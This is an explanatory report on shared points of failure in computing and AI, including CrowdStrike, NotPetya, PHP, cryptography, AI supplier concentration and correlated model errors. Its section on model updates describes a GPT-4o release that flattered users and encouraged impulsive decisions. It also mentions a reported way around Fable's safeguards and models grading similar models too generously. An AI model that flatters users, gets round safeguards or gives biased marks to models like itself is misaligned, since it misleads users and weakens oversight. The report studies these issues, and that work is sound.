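| A mistake in how someone set up a machine | Less likely to work, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone | More likely to work, because somebody has to get every set-up right |
| A flaw in the software | Works on every machine | Works only on machines with that software |
| Trust between machines on a network | The attacker needs a way into the one kind of machine | The attacker needs a way into any one of several kinds |

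Diversity can make a network easier to capture. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way into any given kind of machine. The attacker then has a 10% chance of getting into a network with only one kind, but a 41% chance of getting into at least one kind if the network has five in equal numbers. When the machines trust one another, one may be enough to take over the rest. When they don't, the attacker still gets a tenth of the machines on average, but the chance of getting all of them falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. An organisation therefore benefits from diversity only if it also limits how far its machines trust one another, as the workshop recommended.

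The automatic variation that Birman and Schneider favoured changes how each copy of a program arranges its contents in the computer's memory. Everyone still uses, learns and repairs the same product, but an attack written for one arrangement usually fails on another. A failed attack tends to crash the program, so the technique protects secrets better than it protects services that have to keep running. The technique also can't correct a flaw in a shared standard, because every product that follows the standard has the flaw.

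The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops and to move quickly to Windows Vista, which had this kind of variation built in. The participants based this advice on their belief that attackers got in mainly through set-up mistakes, but they had no data to confirm it.

Uniformity also lets experts protect more computers. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists behind the 2003 paper, later had doubts about its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He added that two systems are little better than one, comparing them with the hundreds of varieties that make South American potatoes diverse. Computers running identical copies of a program can also share the work of monitoring it, as Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis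 proposed in *Application Communities*. If each of 1,000 computers monitors a different thousandth of the program, together they cover all of it with little extra work for each, and a computer that detects an attack can warn the rest.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon new descriptions of suspicious behaviour as data files, which don't require a new version of the program.

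CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through four steps:

1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a way to detect certain attacks. Its definition listed 21 items of information to compare, but the program supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to look at it. The first files that customers received did the same, and caused no trouble.
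3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that did require Falcon to look at the 21st item. The software that checked new files approved it, because that software also assumed there would be 21.
4. Falcon tried to read an item that did not exist. It lacked a check to stop it reading past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike also sent the file without a staged release, which would have exposed only a small share of users first.

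CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

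The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed applied to operating systems, so it might not have covered a security product on so few machines. The outage fits their point about spares better, since a backup server running Falcon on Windows could crash along with the main one. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so organisations that had some could fall back on them.

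Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so a machine often crashed again before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often needed that computer's recovery key first. CrowdStrike could copy the corrected file without limit, but the number of technicians its customers had limited how fast they could make these repairs. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8 million computers would take 2 million hours. CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

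The crashes were a common-cause failure, so disconnecting the crashed machines from the network would not have saved the rest.

### How NotPetya spread

In June 2017, hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya entered companies through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread by itself between computers on their networks, which made disconnecting machines important. Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, lost machines on several continents. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

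The M.E.Doc update was a shared source of infection, much like the CrowdStrike file, but it could directly reach only M.E.Doc's customers. The malware then spread from their computers to others that had never run the program. Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws involved three months before the attack, but an unpatched machine could still expose patched ones that trusted it. Birman and Schneider's workshop had described this danger, and separate networks for each country would have contained much of the spread.

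Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The rebuild required a copy of the directory that controls who can use its network, and NotPetya had destroyed nearly every copy. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office before the infection arrived. Maersk had this copy by luck, whereas American seed companies had kept normal maize lines in 1970 as part of their business.

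### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A rapid update caused the CrowdStrike failure, but rapid updates can also prevent failures. In October 2026, the owners of a large part of the web needed one for PHP, a free programming language that powers some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). Earlier that year, researchers using AI had shown that two flaws in PHP, both more than ten years old, could let outsiders break into web servers. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists versions 5 to 8 as affected.

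PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how they struggled to agree on a fix. Some options risked breaking existing software, and nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, has since asked the companies that run on PHP to fund its security. PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Schneier's argument that a shared system makes expertise go further therefore depends on millions of users sharing the cost of excellent maintenance, which each of them can leave to the others.

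The researchers reported the flaws privately, and the foundation arranged for the largest hosting companies to receive the fixes before the public release. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and somebody then published a working attack online. On 21 October the foundation publicly released emergency fixes for four versions of PHP. Security agencies told operators to install them immediately or disconnect their systems, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

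By 26 October there were still no reports of mass exploitation. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had confirmed 35 successful break-ins, but all were on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Some attacks on real servers did succeed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes the breach of the government-affiliated network to a group with suspected links to China.

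Quick repair probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Whittaker credits early fixes at large hosting companies and thinks luck also played a part, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The light damage can't settle that question, because it could mean either that a good response contained a serious threat or that the threat was never so serious.

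PHP's dominance did make the repair simpler to organise, because one team could write fixes for most of the web and a few hosting companies could install them for many customers. If the same websites had used ten languages, each with its own serious flaw, ten teams would have had to write fixes, although each flaw would have exposed fewer sites.

Repair was much slower outside the big hosting companies. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers also run PHP versions that are no longer supported. Even if 95% of PHP websites installed the fix, the other 5% would make up 3.5% of all websites.

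A repair that everyone installs can also leave everyone with the same gap. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) reported on 23 November that a related flaw had reopened the same route into servers. PHP's users needed updates quickly, but CrowdStrike's users were harmed because a faulty update reached them quickly. Testing an update on a few customers for a week protects the others if the update is faulty, but leaves them exposed to attackers for that week if it fixes a security hole.

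### Encryption as a worldwide monoculture

Encryption is even more uniform than operating systems, because two devices anywhere in the world can connect securely only if they have an algorithm in common. A handful of algorithms therefore protect payments, messages and software updates almost everywhere, including in rival products that share no code. This has a large benefit, since cryptographers around the world test the same few algorithms for years, and a method a company invents for itself rarely gets such scrutiny.

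When a product implements a sound encryption algorithm badly, its maker can issue a patch. If the algorithm itself is broken, every correct implementation fails too, and users need a different algorithm at both ends of each connection. Quick repair helps less with encryption than with a website, because a new algorithm protects only future messages. Anyone who recorded earlier encrypted messages can read them once the old algorithm is broken, even years after they were sent.

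Most current systems for agreeing on secret keys and signing messages depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a problem involving elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so the world is moving from one mathematical monoculture towards another.

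On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave users a new reason to switch quickly to the newer US cryptography standards. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

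Withholding the details gives users time to switch, but leaves most of them unable to tell which of their systems are weak. That time is limited, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, others probably can too. Even these two companies, which knew before almost anyone else, expect to need months to switch, far longer than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file.

A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for certain problems about structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that it does not break either of the new standards, ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST announced, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it had assessed the results and remained confident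 in its standards. NIST's confidence is in the standards as they stand, so it is compatible with the panel's expectation that future research will improve the attack.

In March 2025 NIST chose an algorithm called HQC as a backup for ML-KEM in case someone breaks lattice-based encryption. HQC relies on the mathematics of error-correcting codes, so an advance against lattices would not necessarily weaken it. It needs more computing power than ML-KEM and sends several times as much data, so it is better suited to being a backup than a first choice. NIST expected to finish the standard in 2027. HQC does not produce signatures, but NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method that does not use lattices.

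A backup that uses different mathematics can still be insecure. One of HQC's competitors was SIKE, which relied on neither lattices nor codes. In 2022, weeks after NIST had kept SIKE under consideration, researchers broke one version of it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Each alternative needs years of scrutiny, and only a limited number of cryptographers can provide it. A backup also works only when the products at both ends of a connection support it, so companies would have to install HQC in advance to be able to switch quickly if ML-KEM failed.

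A connection can also use two algorithms together, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. If half the world's connections used ML-KEM and the other half HQC, breaking one algorithm would expose half the traffic, but if every connection used both, it would expose none. Major browsers already combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method. A second layer of encryption gives attackers another obstacle, unlike a second operating system, which gives them another way into a network. Using two algorithms requires extra data and computing on every connection, and adds code that might contain a flaw.

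## What users of AI in different sectors have in common

A hospital, a bank and an airline usually buy AI tools from different companies for different jobs. Those companies mostly build their tools on a few general-purpose AI models, which run in a few firms' data centres on chips from even fewer firms. A single fault in a shared model, data centre or type of chip can therefore disrupt all three organisations.

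### From a doctor's notes to a chip factory

Many hospitals use a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft sells one called Dragon Copilot. Its subsidiary Nuance announced in 2023 that an earlier version would use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its cloud (data centres whose computers it rents out), largely on chips that Nvidia designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes those chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. The hospital has a contract with Microsoft, but probably none with OpenAI, Nvidia, TSMC or ASML.

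| Layer | Largest suppliers | Share | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical note-taking tools, US | Microsoft, Abridge, Ambience | 33%, 30%, 13% | Menlo Ventures' estimate, 2025 |
| Models, by business spending | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27%, 21% | Menlo Ventures' estimate, late 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% | Synergy Research Group's estimate, third quarter of 2025 |
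| AI chips | Nvidia | roughly 80–90% | Analysts' estimates, 2025 |
| Machines for making the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | No other company sells them |

All but the last row are estimates. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, based its figures for models partly on a survey of American companies. Synergy works from company accounts, but Microsoft doesn't publish quarterly revenue for its cloud service alone.

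In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms which outside suppliers they used for AI. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the answers for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data. These figures show how often firms named a supplier, not how much they relied on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) notes that about three quarters of the surveyed firms already used AI, and that large general-purpose models made up roughly a sixth of the uses.

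The lower layers are generally more concentrated, but failures there can take longer to reach users. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but TSMC makes those too. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would build up over months. A data centre outage, by contrast, could cut off a hospital's note-taking tool within minutes.

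### How organisations buy AI

An organisation can buy access to a model directly from its developer, either through staff subscriptions or by connecting its own software to the model and paying for usage. It can also buy access through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers and adds the charges to the customer's existing Amazon bill. This avoids a new round of contracts and security checks, so it encourages companies to choose models their cloud provider already sells.

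Organisations often get an AI model through software they already have. In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude alongside OpenAI's models in its office assistant. At the time, Microsoft was using Claude hosted in Amazon's cloud, so a company that had chosen Microsoft for everything could start depending on Amazon when an administrator switched on Claude.

Governments also use framework contracts, in which one office negotiates the terms and other public bodies buy under them. In August 2025, the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for the same price, and Google charged 47 cents for its model. These low prices gave every agency the same reason to choose the same few suppliers at the same time.

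A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI model in its own product or work, can easily lose track of what it depends on. Tools from several vendors may all run on the same model without the deployer knowing, and a vendor can change models without changing its product's name. European data-protection law helps a little by requiring vendors to disclose which other companies process personal data for them, but they don't have to say which feature uses which model. In the British survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built it.

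### Warnings from scientists and insurers

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts produced for governments in January 2025, had a chapter on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that if critical sectors such as finance and healthcare relied on a few AI systems, a flaw in one system could disrupt all those sectors at once.

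The 2026 edition has no such chapter, and its two chapters on systemic risk cover jobs and human autonomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities after a consultation on making the report more useful, so the missing chapter isn't evidence that the danger has shrunk. They also report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, though adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

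*The AI resilience challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, distinguishes two ways for losses to spread, according to Cueto (2026) in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. In "concentration", many organisations rely on one provider, model or data centre, so a single disruption affects them all. In "correlation", separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even though no supplier has failed. People may notice correlated mistakes only when complaints or lawsuits accumulate at unconnected organisations.

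The researchers also sort AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely the losses could spread:

1. Limited losses with causes that people understand, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover.
2. Losses with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once.
3. Errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable.
4. Systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance.

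The CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which the report uses as an example of shared dependence, seems to belong in the second zone because engineers could identify the faulty file. A risk can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or get better at recovering.

The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study offers a useful way to sort the risks, but not to estimate their size.

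A company that insures hospitals in Norway and airlines in Brazil counts on them not to claim in the same week. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla argue, in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, that spreading policies across countries and industries gives too little protection when the customers use nearly identical systems. Insurers themselves also tend to rely on the same AI suppliers, as a Zurich executive observed in an interview with Bain.

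Zurich suggests watching the insurance market for early signs of trouble, such as rising premiums and new exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters report that in August 2026 several cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. New exclusions were therefore not yet common in cyber insurance.

### When the cloud fails

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world. Two parts of the automated system that maintained the internet addresses of Amazon's database service tried to update the same record at once. This left the record empty, so other programs could no longer find the database. Engineers fixed the address in under three hours, but services that depended on the database had developed problems of their own, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

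Users of banks, games, messaging apps and government websites in over 60 countries sent more than 17 million outage reports to the website Downdetector. The AI search engine Perplexity also went down. A fault in Virginia stopped British customers from reaching their bank accounts, partly because many companies had placed important systems there.

A month later, on 18 November, both ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users. Their developers are rivals with separate models, but both used Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. A change to a Cloudflare database had roughly doubled the size of a file, and the program that read the file crashed because the file now exceeded a fixed size limit. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare finished the repair after nearly six. An office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT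 could have lost access to both at once.

### When an update makes a model worse

A faulty model can keep answering, which makes its failure harder to notice than an outage. An update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI has not published how many of them received harmful answers.

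OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, but a staged release can catch only the problems that somebody measures. Those users seemed to like the update, as one would expect when a model has become too eager to please. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

The update changed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can usually request a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. Those that had done so would have avoided the fault.

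Another case, from August and September 2025, lasted much longer. Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change then made it more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began correcting it on 4 September. On Amazon Bedrock, it never affected more than 0.18% of requests. Customers of the same model can thus have quite different exposure to a fault depending on where they buy access, because each seller runs its own servers.

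Shelby calls this kind of failure silent degradation. A bank whose credit model gets slowly worse still receives every score on time, so monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will not detect the problem. The bank has to compare the scores with later repayments to discover it, which could take months. By then the same fault may have affected every other lender using the model.

### When a government or supplier cuts off access

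On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

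Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The disruption was milder than it might have been because customers could still use Anthropic's other models or switch to a competitor's.

The US government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the same concern could have justified switching off its competitors. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A foreign hospital that buys from two American suppliers is protected against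 one going bankrupt, but not against a US government decision that covers both.

The legal basis for the order was new. The Commerce Department had long not treated using software over the internet as an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Anthropic has announced that DXC Technology, a large IT contractor, will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, so a future order could cause the same kind of interruption at a bank that has never dealt with Anthropic.

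The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was slower and has lasted longer. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. CBS News reports that the order took effect immediately for most agencies, but the Defense Department had up to six months because its systems already relied on Claude.

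During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. On 6 March, his department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

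In August a judge in California ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, but in September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different law, ruled two to one for the department. That decision let the department continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The removal was apparently still unfinished three weeks after the 180 days ran out, though the lawsuits may have delayed it.

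The appeals court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the department considered necessary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the California judge doubted the fear was genuine, because officials had kept seeking work with the company. Whatever the department's motive, a supplier can change or withdraw any model that runs on its own computers, whoever the buyer is.

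### Why switching is hard

Connecting a tool to a different model can take an afternoon, but checking that the tool still works takes much longer. This is because its makers have usually adjusted their instructions to the old model's behavior, and any extra training they gave that model doesn't transfer to the new one.

Suppose a hospital will accept a new model for its note-taking tool only if the model makes a dangerous mistake, such as omitting an allergy, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes. To be 95% confident of this, doctors would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no such mistake. At five minutes a note, that would take 250 hours. A model that averaged one such mistake per 1,000 notes would fail this test 95% of the time, so the hospital needs either a clearly better model or a much larger test.

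Computing capacity may also run short if many users switch suppliers at once. Menlo estimates that the largest model supplier receives 40% of business spending on models. If that supplier stopped operating and all its customers moved to the others, those suppliers would have about two thirds more work. They could not obtain enough extra chips within a week and would probably have to ration access, as Baxter rationed IV fluids after Hurricane Helene.

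### What downloadable weights protect against

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Many of the best such models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting the Chinese ones because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The chairs called this adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

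The chairs are arguing for a ban, so they have reason to stress how hard later removal would be. The Defense Department allowed only 180 days to remove Claude. But the department could start from its contracts with a single supplier. A company can download a free model without signing anything, adapt it and build it into products it sells to others, so finding every copy could take longer than replacing them.

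Downloaded weights protect a user from several of the failures described above. The developer cannot withdraw or alter the user's copy, and an outage at the developer's data centre doesn't affect it. A hospital with a suitable model on its own computers could have kept using it throughout the June shutdown. A government can still make using the model illegal, but it cannot switch it off remotely.

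Running a downloaded model gives less protection against outages to the many users who run it in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, since an outage there stops them too. Users who run their own copies also need chips and skilled staff, and have to install improvements themselves. Every copy has the original's flaws. If researchers discover a dangerous one, the developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot replace the copies people already have and may not know who has them.

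## How alike the errors of different AI models are

Buying from two AI developers better protects an organisation against one of them going offline, but it protects against wrong answers only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a bank uses one company's model to assess loan applications and another's to check the decisions, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model repeats 1 in 20 of the first one's mistakes and catches the rest, but if their mistakes are identical, it catches none. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse".

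### Why different brands might make the same mistakes

Companies first train their language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the same public websites and books. A false claim repeated on thousands of web pages can therefore end up in every company's model.

Gaps in the data can have the same effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives an example in which several companies train models on the same records, which by chance include nobody from a small group of qualified people. All the models may then reject everyone in that group, because nothing in the records shows that these people are qualified.

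If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 people, a set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no one from it. If five companies share that set, there is a 37% chance that all five of their models have this gap. If each company collects its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five models have the gap is only 0.7%, though there is a 90% chance that at least one does. If the companies pool all 5,000 records, the chance of any gap is 0.7%. Sharing a small set of data is therefore dangerous, though sharing a large one can be safer than working separately.

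Cohen and colleagues also distinguish between mistakes caused by the data and mistakes caused by chance during training. Retraining on the same records with different random choices can correct mistakes caused by chance, but not those caused by the data.

Developers also use similar designs and similar methods for teaching models to give answers that people like. Some use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A model trained this way can learn the other model's mistakes along with its skills, so one company's model may have errors that came from another company's.

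### Separating agreement from accuracy

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% if each were right only half the time.

Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, adjusts for this:

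CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement expected by chance includes the questions that both models would get right and those on which both would happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. On questions with four options, it works like this:

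| Accuracy of each model | Agreement expected by chance | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 81% | 81% | about 0 |

The table counts only each model's final answer. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that divide their probability about evenly between the same two options count as partly agreeing, even if their final answers differ.

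CAPA assumes that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but on many questions one wrong option attracts more mistakes than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' answers to estimate the chance of a match on each question. Its measure, which counts only matching wrong answers, gave lower figures than CAPA for the same pairs of models but ranked the pairs in almost the same order. Comparisons between pairs are therefore more reliable than any single figure for how alike two models are.

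The test can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so the models may have been right in those cases.

### What the large comparisons found

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used published results from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and from Stanford University's HELM project. They then estimated how much of the agreement was associated with a shared company, a shared design or high accuracy.

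| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both came from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both had the same base design | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both were much more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

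"Much more accurate" here means one standard deviation above the average, a level that roughly one model in six exceeds. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company, but on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and a shared design together mattered more than accuracy. The studies agree that better models make more similar mistakes, but they don't show that a model's origin is unimportant.

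Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The reason is not known, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that direct copying within a company wouldn't inflate the results. The more accurate models were more alike on both tests. Better models miss mainly the harder questions, but this may not explain the trend, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.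 Its cause remains unclear.

Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared some of those ratings with ratings they made themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between the two models' errors was about 0.65.

In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. About 20% got none when the employers used a variety of language models, and 75% would have got none if all the employers had used the same model. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuited to the job, and good models should all reject them.

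The results were more favourable to shared models when each employer had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Employers made the best hires when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Applicants who got offers did best when all employers used one model, because the same people received several offers and could take the job they liked most.

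Similar mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers without showing them the correct answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a Llama model's. But the smaller Qwen had scored lower than the Llama on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% against 51%. Across all nine markers, models that made similar mistakes to the marker got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

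### Nine models, about two opinions

Later studies examined how much an organisation gains by combining several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. With independent errors, a vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

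Question difficulty explained only 7–14% of the vote's shortfall. In about half of the mistakes in the 51 cases, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none, which suggests a shared tendency. Human annotators also shared mistakes, but fewer, with an effective number of 5.8 by the same measure.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models.

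Another low figure, from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), is weaker evidence that models make similar errors. The paper estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, but it measures the correlation between their answers rather than their errors. Agreement therefore counts as correlation even when all five correctly recognise a package that contains encryption.

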